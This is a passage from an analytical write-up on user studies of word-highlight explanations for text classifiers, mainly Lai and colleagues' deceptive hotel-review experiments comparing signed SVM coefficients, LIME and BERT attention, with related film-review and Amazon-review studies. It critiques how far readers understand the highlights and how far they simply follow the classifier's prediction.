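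accuracy = 0.87 × (share followed when correct) + 0.13 × (1 − share followed when wrong)

Readers followed correct predictions more often with the real heatmap than with the random one, which raised their accuracy by 4.3 points. They also followed wrong predictions more often (74.1% against 65.9%), which lowered it by 1.1 points. The share of wrong predictions they followed should have fallen if the highlights had helped them recognise the SVM's mistakes, but the SVM made few mistakes, so the rise is uncertain. Overall, readers followed the SVM's label significantly more often with the real heatmap (78.7% against 73.4%), so the choice of words did affect them, though it may only have made the SVM look more credible.

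Lai and Tan also falsely told additional groups of readers that the SVM was right only 50% of the time. These readers were still significantly more accurate than those who saw the label without any statement about accuracy. When the message added that 50% meant 5 correct answers out of 10, readers followed the label about 10 percentage points less often. Apparently, stating a percentage had made the label more persuasive, whatever the percentage was.

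### Signed highlights after a tutorial

Lai and colleagues introduced signed highlights in a later set of three experiments with a common design. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Each experiment had 480 participants from the United States, recruited on Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned to six groups of 80. Nobody could take part twice. Participants passed attention checks, went through a tutorial if their group had one, and judged 20 random reviews from the 320 in the test set. Each group therefore produced five judgements per test review. Participants earned $2.50, plus five cents for each correct answer.

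In the second experiment, all groups received the same tutorial and differed only in the help they got afterwards. The tutorial showed a list of guidelines for 15 seconds, then ten example reviews, then the guidelines again. For each example, participants guessed the class, then saw the right answer, the SVM's prediction and the red and green highlights for at least ten seconds. The SVM had classified all ten examples correctly.

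Lai gives these results, along with the average time that each group took for its 20 reviews:

| Help shown with the review | Accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 7.0 |
| Unsigned highlights | 57.8% | 6.2 |
| Signed highlights | 70.7% | 6.9 |
| Signed highlights and label | 72.3% | 6.0 |
| The same, with guidelines available | 70.5% | 7.0 |
| The same, with an accuracy statement as well | 74.0% | 6.7 |

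The SVM scored 86.3%, well above every group of readers. An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, found that the kind of help readers received clearly affected their accuracy (p = 5 × 10⁻²⁵) and accounted for 23% of the variation in it.

Lai and colleagues then compared pairs of groups with Tukey's test, which corrects for the number of comparisons. The group given unsigned highlights did not differ significantly from the group given no help (p = 0.67). The group given signed highlights did significantly better than both (p < 0.001). None of the three groups given more than signed highlights did significantly better than the group given only signed highlights.

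Unsigned highlights helped somewhat in the earlier study, but its readers had seen only three training examples. After the longer tutorial, readers scored 60.4% without help, already above the 57.6% reached by the earlier study's heatmap group. The tutorial may have already taught them anything the blue highlights could remind them of. The blue highlights also mark words for both classes in the same way, so a reader who has forgotten which words suggest deception can't tell from the highlights.

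### Do the colours give away the prediction?

Signed highlights improved accuracy by 12.9 points over unsigned ones on the same words. Readers may have used the signs to understand the review better, or they may have compared the amounts of red and green and chosen the class with more colour. If they compared colours, they were following the SVM's prediction even though it wasn't stated.

Lai and Tan anticipated this problem and left the signs out of their highlights "to avoid revealing predicted labels". In a footnote about their third experiment, however, Lai and colleagues write that showing only signed highlights avoids the potential effect of predicted labels. This holds only if readers can't work out the label from the colours, and they easily can in a review like the Chicago one, which has seven red words and three green.

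The effect of adding the label supports this explanation. In the earlier study, adding it to unsigned highlights raised accuracy by 14.9 points, from 57.6% to 72.5%. In the later study, adding it to signed highlights raised accuracy by only 1.6 points, from 70.7% to 72.3%, as one would expect if the signs had already given readers most of the information in the label. Signed highlights alone also gave roughly the same accuracy as unsigned highlights with a label. The two studies had different participants and tutorials, so the comparison is only approximate.

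The label may have helped even though the gain wasn't significant. With 80 readers per group and 20 reviews per reader, the 95% margin of error for a difference between two groups is at least 3 points. The true gain could have been 4 or 5 points, but a gain near 15 is very unlikely.

Following wouldn't have to be common to explain the result. Suppose that the balance of colours always matches the SVM's class, and that readers copy it on 40% of the reviews and decide the rest as they would without help. Their accuracy would be

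0.4 × 86.3% + 0.6 × 60.4% = 70.8%

This is almost exactly what the signed-highlight group achieved. If the colours sometimes indicate the wrong class, readers would have to copy them more often to reach the same figure. Anyone with the SVM could check how often they do by adding up the ten coloured words in each of the 320 test reviews and comparing the result with the predicted class.

Signed highlights could reveal nothing more than the label and still do much better than a bare label, which gave only 61.9% in the earlier study. Adding a random heatmap to the label raised that figure to 69.3% without adding any information, so highlights make a label more persuasive. The tutorial also gave readers a reason to trust the SVM by showing them ten correct predictions in a row.

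Readers may also be willing to rely on the SVM only up to a point. They might have reached 70.7% by understanding the words and then ignored the label when it appeared, and the lack of a gain from the label doesn't rule this out. The times in the table are weak evidence for this. Readers with signed highlights alone took almost as long as readers without help, while those who also saw the label were about a minute faster. If readers with signed highlights alone had only been comparing colours, they would probably have been faster too. Lai reports no significance tests for these times, and some participants may have paused or done other things during the task.

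The best evidence of understanding comes from how readers responded to the SVM's mistakes. Readers who saw signed highlights and the label followed 77.5% of correct predictions but only 61.1% of wrong ones, a gap of 16.4 points. In the earlier study, the gap for readers who saw unsigned highlights and a label was 5.3 points, so readers in the later experiment were better at recognising when to disagree.

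They might have done this by noticing that the SVM relied on an irrelevant word, such as "on" in "on hand". They could also have used the balance of colours to judge how confident the SVM was, without learning what fake reviews are like. A reader who follows the colours when one clearly outweighs the other, and ignores them when they are evenly matched, will disagree more often when the SVM is wrong. This is because a linear classifier tends to make its mistakes when the score is close to zero, and red and green are often more evenly matched in those reviews.

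Lai and colleagues also report that 26 of the 320 participants who saw signed highlights, with or without other help, did better than the SVM on the 20 reviews they were given. That is 8.1%, compared with 0.4% in their first experiment, which offered no help during the test. They take this as a sign that people and models together might outperform models alone. But someone who copied the SVM on 19 reviews and contradicted it on one chosen at random would beat it whenever it was wrong on that review, or 13.8% of the time. The 8.1% therefore doesn't prove that those participants understood anything the SVM had missed.

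Lai and colleagues conclude that readers perform about as well with signed highlights alone as with highlights and the predicted label, and that leaving out the label therefore gives them more control over the decision. The performance claim is well supported, but the claim about control assumes that hiding the label reduces its influence. If readers can work out the label from the colours, it still influences them, and they may not realise they are following a machine. Signed highlights do give readers who disagree something specific to dispute, but it is unknown how many use them this way.

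### Separating understanding from following

An experiment could test whether signed highlights help readers only because the balance of colours reveals the classifier's prediction. After the same tutorial, one group would see ordinary signed highlights. A second would see the five strongest words for each class, shaded so that every review contains equal amounts of red and green. This would keep the information about single words but remove the cue from the colour balance. A third group would see no highlights. If the second group did better than the third, the gain couldn't come from a prediction revealed by the colours. If it did no better, the usual benefit of signed highlights would probably come from readers following the revealed prediction.

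The balanced version exaggerates weak evidence for one class in many reviews. A fourth group could test the opposite change by seeing the same number of red and green highlights as the first group, in the same shades, but on randomly chosen words. The balance of colours would still reveal the class, but the words would be useless as evidence. If this group scored the same as the first, readers wouldn't need the right words. A lower score would be harder to interpret, because readers who had just completed the tutorial might notice the odd words and stop trusting the colours.

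The choice of reviews also matters. The SVM misclassified only 44 of the 320 test reviews, so a random set of 20 would contain fewer than three of its mistakes on average, and following it would nearly always give the right answer. If the SVM were wrong on half of the reviews, a reader who always followed it would score 50%. Any group that understood the highlights should score higher than that, and higher than readers without help on the same reviews, some of which are probably hard for people too.

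Groups of 80 readers would be large enough to detect a difference of about 5 points. Detecting a 2-point difference with 80% probability would require at least 400 readers in each group.

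## Which highlights help people decide

Readers did much better with highlights from the linear SVM when the colours showed which class each word supported. In their third experiment, Lai and colleagues tested whether highlights from BERT help as much, using both its attention weights and LIME's explanations of its predictions.

### The third experiment

The design was the same as in the second experiment, with another 480 people in six groups. Each group saw one kind of highlight, either after a tutorial or with no training at all, and nobody saw the classifier's predicted label. Lai gives the exact accuracies, along with the share of each tutorial group that found the tutorial useful:

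| Highlights | Colours | Accuracy, no tutorial | Accuracy, tutorial | Found it useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM coefficients | red and green | 64.1% | 72.8% | 85.0% |
| LIME on BERT | red and green | 59.2% | 64.9% | 57.5% |
| BERT attention | blue | 54.1% | 58.2% | 47.5% |

The SVM was the less accurate classifier, but its highlights were more useful to readers. The differences between the three kinds of highlight were all statistically significant (p < 0.001), and so was the effect of the tutorial.

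The kind of highlight accounted for 13% of the variation in readers' accuracy and the tutorial for 4.9%. These shares are small partly because the test had only 20 reviews. With so few reviews, a reader who would get 65% right in the long run will typically score about 11 percentage points above or below that by chance.

Lai and colleagues conclude that simple models make better explanations for people than deep ones. But the groups also had different highlighting methods, highlight colours and tutorials, each of which could have affected the scores.

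### What the tutorials taught

The tutorial worked as in the second experiment but left out the guidelines. A program chose its ten example reviews by a rule based on spaced repetition, the finding that people remember things better when they meet them again after a gap. It looks for the ten reviews that maximise

Σ U_j I_j, where I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij)

W_ij is the importance of word j in training review i, or zero if the word isn't among the ten highlighted there. I_j is therefore large for words that get strong highlights in many reviews. U_j is 1 if the tutorial highlights word j in two examples at least three places apart, and 0 otherwise. For "Chicago", U_j would be 1 if the tutorial highlighted it in the second and fifth examples, but 0 if it highlighted it only in the second and third.

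The program ran this rule separately for each kind of highlight, so the three tutorial groups studied different reviews. The rule probably suits the SVM best. BERT's highlights cover a wider variety of words, so fewer of them can recur within ten examples.

In their first experiment, Lai and colleagues had tested several tutorials without giving readers any help afterwards. All the highlights in these tutorials came from the SVM. One group saw only the list of guidelines. Another saw examples chosen by SP-LIME, a rule from Ribeiro and colleagues that counts a word as soon as one example highlights it. Lai reports these results:

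| Tutorial | Accuracy | Found it useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | – |
| Guidelines | 60.4% | 80.0% |
| Ten random examples | 60.9% | 61.3% |
| Ten examples, SP-LIME | 57.8% | 72.5% |
| Ten examples, spaced repetition | 57.9% | 65.0% |
| Guidelines and spaced repetition | 59.2% | 90.0% |

Only the guidelines and the random examples did significantly better than having no tutorial, and the tutorials did not differ significantly from one another. Choosing the examples carefully brought no measurable benefit over choosing them at random. A single page of guidelines, which readers had to keep open for at least 30 seconds, was about as effective as ten worked examples.

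Readers' opinions did not reliably show what had helped them. Nine in ten liked the combination of guidelines and examples, which led to 59.2% accuracy. Readers rated the random examples least useful but were most accurate with them, though the accuracies are too close together to rank.

Training seems to help more when the highlights stay visible. The tutorial of spaced-repetition examples from the SVM raised accuracy by 3.3 points when readers afterwards worked without help, and by 8.7 points when they kept the SVM's highlights. The difference is only slightly larger than chance could produce, and the two figures come from separate experiments. If the difference is real, the tutorial may have taught readers what the colours meant or persuaded them to rely on the colours.

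### The missing sign

Attention was the only method whose highlights had no sign, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its word choice from the effect of the blue colour. In the second experiment, unsigned highlights from the SVM led to 57.8% accuracy after a tutorial, almost the same as the 58.2% for attention. Signed SVM highlights led to accuracy 12.9 points higher than unsigned ones. The missing sign could therefore account for nearly all of the 14.6-point advantage that the SVM's highlights had over attention's in the third experiment.

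Comparing groups across experiments is risky because people were randomly assigned to groups within each experiment, but not to the experiments themselves. The risk seems small here, since two pairs of nearly identical conditions differed by only about one and two points. Readers who had the guidelines and spaced-repetition examples, and then no help, scored 59.2% in the first experiment and 60.4% in the second. Readers with signed SVM highlights scored 70.7% in the second and 72.8% in the third, after slightly different tutorials.

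The first experiment also compared attention highlights with no highlights and found almost no difference in readers' scores. Without a tutorial, readers scored 54.6% with no highlights and 54.1% with attention highlights. After spaced-repetition examples, the scores were 57.9% and 58.2%.

The tutorial should have given the group with unsigned SVM highlights an advantage. Its readers saw red and green words in the tutorial and lost the signs only during the test. The attention group saw blue words in both the tutorial and the test, so its readers had to work out from ten labelled examples which words suggested deception. The two groups still scored the same, which suggests that readers need to see a word's sign when they make the decision. They may not remember the signs of dozens of words after a few minutes of training.

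Even with signs, attention might not do as well as the SVM. LIME's highlights have signs, but they raised accuracy to only 64.9%, and a sign can't help much on a word that has little to do with the class. A fair test would show one group LIME's words in blue and another group attention's words coloured using the gradient. If accuracy with the blue LIME highlights was about 58%, the sign would explain LIME's lead over attention, but if it stayed near 65%, the explanation would be that LIME chose better words.

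### Why the SVM beat LIME on BERT

The SVM's highlights and LIME's were both red and green, so the sign can't explain why readers did 7.9 points better with the SVM's.

Lai and colleagues blame the complexity of BERT, which can combine words and use their order. If BERT treats "back" as suspicious only in a phrase like "I will be back", highlighting just "back" in red doesn't show the reader that the phrase matters. The reader could then wrongly suspect the next review because it mentions a back entrance.

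A related explanation is that the SVM's colours are consistent. It gives "chicago" the same sign in every review, so a reader can learn it once. LIME fits a new surrogate for each review, so the same word may be red in one and green in the next. In the small study with graduate students, 7 of the 12 who saw examples relied on memorised words. One went through a review reciting "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". This strategy works only if each word keeps its colour across reviews, as it does with the SVM.

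Most of the SVM's advantage doesn't depend on the tutorial. The SVM was already 4.9 points ahead among readers who had no tutorial. The tutorial widened the lead by 3 points, which is within the range of chance for groups of this size. Readers without a tutorial could still have learned by noticing words that kept the same colour over 20 reviews.

The balance of colours may matter more. Readers can often infer the SVM's prediction by comparing the amounts of red and green, but this may be harder with LIME. LIME's surrogate has a separate intercept for each review, which is roughly its output when all the words are missing. If BERT tends to classify nearly empty texts as deceptive, the surrogate for a fake review starts from a high probability of deception. The coloured words can then add little to that probability, so the review may not look very red.

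We can calculate how large this effect would have to be if readers copied the colours on some reviews and otherwise scored 57.9%, as they did after the same kind of tutorial without help. If the colours always matched the classifier's prediction, readers would have to copy the SVM on about half of the reviews to reach 72.8%, but BERT on only a fifth to reach 64.9%. If readers instead copied equally often in both groups, LIME's colours would have to have pointed to the correct class in only 71% of reviews, although BERT was right in 90.9%. Anyone with the highlights for the 320 test reviews could check how often the colours pointed to the correct class, without recruiting any readers.

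LIME's own errors are another candidate, since some of its words may be in the top ten by chance or have the wrong sign.

The experiment also had no group that saw LIME's highlights for the SVM, so we can't tell whether BERT or LIME caused the lower score. The likely cause would be BERT if such a group did as well as the readers who saw the coefficients, and LIME if it scored about 65%. Until someone runs that test, the result supports using highlights from this SVM's coefficients for this task, but it is weaker evidence that deep models are inherently harder to explain.

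### Film reviews in one colour

Bhan and colleagues used the same colour for every method, and attention was as helpful as LIME and SHAP. They recruited 100 employees of a data science consulting firm. Of these, 50 judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, 25 sorted films into horror and comedy, and 25 sorted them into action and drama. (Another passage of the paper gives twice these numbers.) Each person classified 100 texts. For each text, a program randomly chose whether the blue shading came from attention, LIME, SHAP or random scores. The same people therefore saw all four kinds of highlights, which removes differences in skill between groups.

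These are the average response times and accuracies:

| Task | Attention | LIME | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 10.52 s, 96.1% | 10.83 s, 96.4% | 10.74 s, 95.4% | 11.21 s, 95.2% |
| Horror or comedy | 9.13 s, 80.9% | 8.72 s, 79.1% | 8.74 s, 80.4% | 8.79 s, 79.9% |
| Action or drama | 10.85 s, 85.9% | 11.25 s, 84.9% | 11.66 s, 80.0% | 12.28 s, 83.0% |

Attention made readers about 6% faster than random highlights on the sentiment task and 12% faster on action and drama. Both differences were significant. On horror and comedy, no method gave a significant gain in speed. With 25 readers, each method had about 625 judgements per genre task, so a gain in accuracy over random highlights would need to be roughly 4 points to be distinguishable from chance. Attention's gains were smaller, between 0.9 and 2.9 points.

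There was also no group without highlights. Random blue words may distract a reader, so attention could look helpful merely because it distracts less.

LIME's advantage disappeared once it had only one colour, which fits the idea that the lack of a sign explains much of attention's poor results on hotel reviews. But readers also understand the cues in film reviews better. They already know that "boring" is negative and that "zombie" suggests horror, so a blue highlight only has to make them notice the word. In a hotel review, they don't know which class "my" indicates, and a blue highlight doesn't show it.

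The selection of texts also helped every method. Bhan and colleagues used only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, and the negative scores were removed, so every word that LIME and SHAP highlighted counted towards the right answer. Readers of the hotel reviews, by contrast, also saw texts that the classifier had mislabelled, where most of the evidence may point to the wrong answer.

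Readers answered faster when the classifier was more certain. Bhan and colleagues take this as evidence of a link between a classifier's certainty and the quality of the explanation. But reviews classified with high certainty are probably easy for people too, so readers might have been just as fast on those texts without highlights.

### Speed, satisfaction and trust

Helping readers decide and pleasing them are different goals. Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, asked 42 people recruited online to judge film reviews from IMDB. The explanations were for a linear SVM with 86.3% accuracy, and they came in four forms:

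- LIME's words for that review
- important words from a logistic regression trained to imitate the SVM on the whole collection
- rules from a decision tree trained in the same way
- rules from Anchors, a method that looks for one or a few words whose presence is nearly enough to settle the prediction

Each person classified eight reviews, one with and one without each kind of explanation. They then rated all four explanations of another review from 1 to 5, and chose the one they trusted most for a last review. Of the 42 participants, 39 gave a valid answer to the question about trust:

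| Explanation | Average satisfaction | Chosen as most trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3.04 | 27 |
| Decision tree | 2.96 | 9 |
| Anchors | 2.62 | 1 |
| LIME | 2.55 | 2 |

Anchors did best on speed, although almost nobody trusted it most. Its rules shortened response times, while the word lists from LIME and logistic regression generally lengthened them. But Cesarini and colleagues don't report how often people were right, so the faster readers may have been less careful. The reviews shown with and without an explanation were also different, and each person supplied only one time for each condition, so differences between the reviews could have affected the comparison.

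LIME got low ratings even though its scores closely tracked the SVM's behaviour. When the vocabulary had 10,000 words, the scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the changes in the SVM's output as words were removed. People preferred the words from the logistic regression because these made sense to them. A few participants said that the words in the decision tree's rules were "really related to the movie". These judgements are about plausibility, which is also what someone would measure by asking readers which highlights they like.

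The preference for the logistic regression suggests a way to explain BERT. A developer could train a linear classifier to reproduce BERT's labels on many reviews, then highlight words according to its coefficients. Each word would keep the same colour in every review, as it does with the SVM. The highlights would be faithful to BERT only to the extent that the two models' predictions match. In the film study, the logistic regression matched the SVM's predictions 99% of the time, but both models were linear. A linear classifier would probably match BERT less often.

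### Words that make no sense to readers

A highlight can be faithful, signed and clearly visible, and still be of little use to someone who doesn't know why the word matters. The 12 students who were confused by the coloured words made up reasons to help them remember. Some of these reasons were good. One student noticed that a review had nothing specific to offer, which is close to a guideline he had never seen. Another student's reason was poor. He or she decided that nobody would spend the time to write a review of more than five lines, although Ott and colleagues had matched the genuine positive reviews to the fakes in length.

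People will also invent reasons for random highlights. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) describes a study in which Schuff and colleagues highlighted random words in reviews and told participants that these words predicted the sentiment, and the participants came up with explanations.

Qu and colleagues then tested what makes an odd but genuine cue understandable. They trained logistic regressions on Amazon reviews of five kinds of product, including car parts and pet supplies. "Problems" predicted a positive review, because satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". "Fit" predicted a negative review of a car part, because customers mention a bad fit but take a good one for granted.

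To find more words like these, they asked a language model how positive each word sounds and looked for words whose coefficients didn't match its answers. The language model's estimates correlated with people's judgements of 600 words at 0.91, so a program can find most of the confusing highlights before any reader sees them.

In the main test, 300 people each studied four such words. They judged whether the word predicted positive or negative reviews, listed situations in which customers might use it that way, and said whether a program should treat it as strong evidence. The correct answer to the last question was always yes, because removing the word made the classifier significantly worse. One group of 50 saw only the word. The other five groups also saw some combination of 50 example reviews, short phrases containing the word, and a pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews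 contained it.

Without any of these tools, people judged the sentiment correctly half of the time, no better than a coin toss. In only a quarter of cases did they both get the sentiment right and accept the word as strong evidence. The next table shows which tools made a statistically significant improvement:

| Tool | Sentiment right | Sentiment right and word accepted | Valid situations listed |
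|---|---|---|---|
| Example reviews | No | Yes | Yes |
| Short phrases | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Examples and pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Phrases and pie chart | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Like a signed highlight, the pie chart showed people which class a word supports. People using the chart gave the right answer but struggled to say when the word would be used that way, and they didn't find the chart more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than having no tool. Phrases showed people why the word supports that class, and combining them with the chart improved all three measures. No tool raised people's confidence, even when their answers improved.

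The study tested whether people understood single words, not whether they then judged whole reviews better. The phrases may also be harder to produce for hotel reviews. The program keeps a phrase only if the language model rates it clearly positive or clearly negative, as with "no more problems". But "our stay in Chicago" is not obviously deceptive, so a program would have to compare how often each phrase occurs in fake and genuine reviews instead.

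A pie chart for "chicago" would still show a reader that most of the reviews containing the word were fake, and a few phrases from each class might show that genuine guests name streets and landmarks while writers of fake reviews name the city. The guidelines in the hotel-review tutorials were meant to teach the same thing in general terms. All eight students who read them could recall and apply a couple of the rules, but those asked about the list found it too long to remember and wanted to keep it beside the reviews.

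### Following the model and catching its mistakes

A reader who understands the highlights should be able to tell when the classifier is wrong. That is also the only way a person and a classifier can do better together than the classifier does alone. The formula for a reader's accuracy shows how hard this is. With the SVM, which is right on 86.3% of reviews, a reader gains only if

0.137 × (share of wrong predictions rejected) > 0.863 × (share of correct predictions rejected)

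The reader must therefore be more than 6.3 times as likely to reject a wrong prediction as a correct one. In the second experiment, readers who saw signed highlights and the predicted label were only 1.7 times as likely to do so. With BERT the required ratio would be about 10, because a more accurate classifier makes fewer mistakes for the reader to catch and more correct predictions that the reader might wrongly reject.

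Readers could tell the two apart to some extent, though in Lai and Tan's study the difference was significant in only two of the five groups that saw a label. In the second experiment, adding guidelines or a statement of the SVM's accuracy didn't significantly change how often readers followed the label.

For the third experiment, Lai and colleagues report only overall accuracy for each kind of highlight, which doesn't show why readers with LIME's highlights copied BERT less often and scored lower. The colours may have confused them, which would be a weakness of LIME, or they may have noticed BERT's mistakes but also rejected too many of its correct predictions. Splitting each group's answers by whether BERT was right would distinguish these cases. The two film-review studies can't help, because one used only correct predictions and the other didn't report its readers' accuracy.

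Results from other tasks give little reason to expect highlights to expose errors. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested whether people could predict which photographs of birds a neural network would identify correctly. They randomly divided 180 people into nine groups. Five groups saw maps of the important parts of each image, made by methods that included LIME, and one saw no explanation. The people who saw maps predicted no better than those who saw no explanation, although Akula and Zhu give no figures for this comparison. Despite the paper's title, none of the five methods simply displays a transformer's attention weights, so the result concerns highlighted images in general.

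The three remaining groups saw other kinds of explanation. One kind described the prediction using concepts such as stripes, and another showed how the image would have to change for the network to give a different answer. Both did better than the maps. A coloured area shows which part of the image affected the prediction, but people have to guess what in that part mattered, much as they have to guess which way a blue word moved the prediction.

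Lai and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people who saw a risk-assessment tool's predictions were still less accurate than the tool. They also cite a study in which explanations didn't help people predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

An edited hotel review could show readers what would change the classifier's prediction. Lai and colleagues suggest letting readers add or remove words and sentences to see how the prediction changes. A reader who suspects that a mention of Chicago caused a wrong label could replace it with a street name and see whether the label changes. Lai and colleagues also suggest asking readers to propose a reason for a highlighted word and then testing that reason on the model. Their experiments used only fixed highlights, so we don't yet know whether these methods would help readers catch more mistakes.
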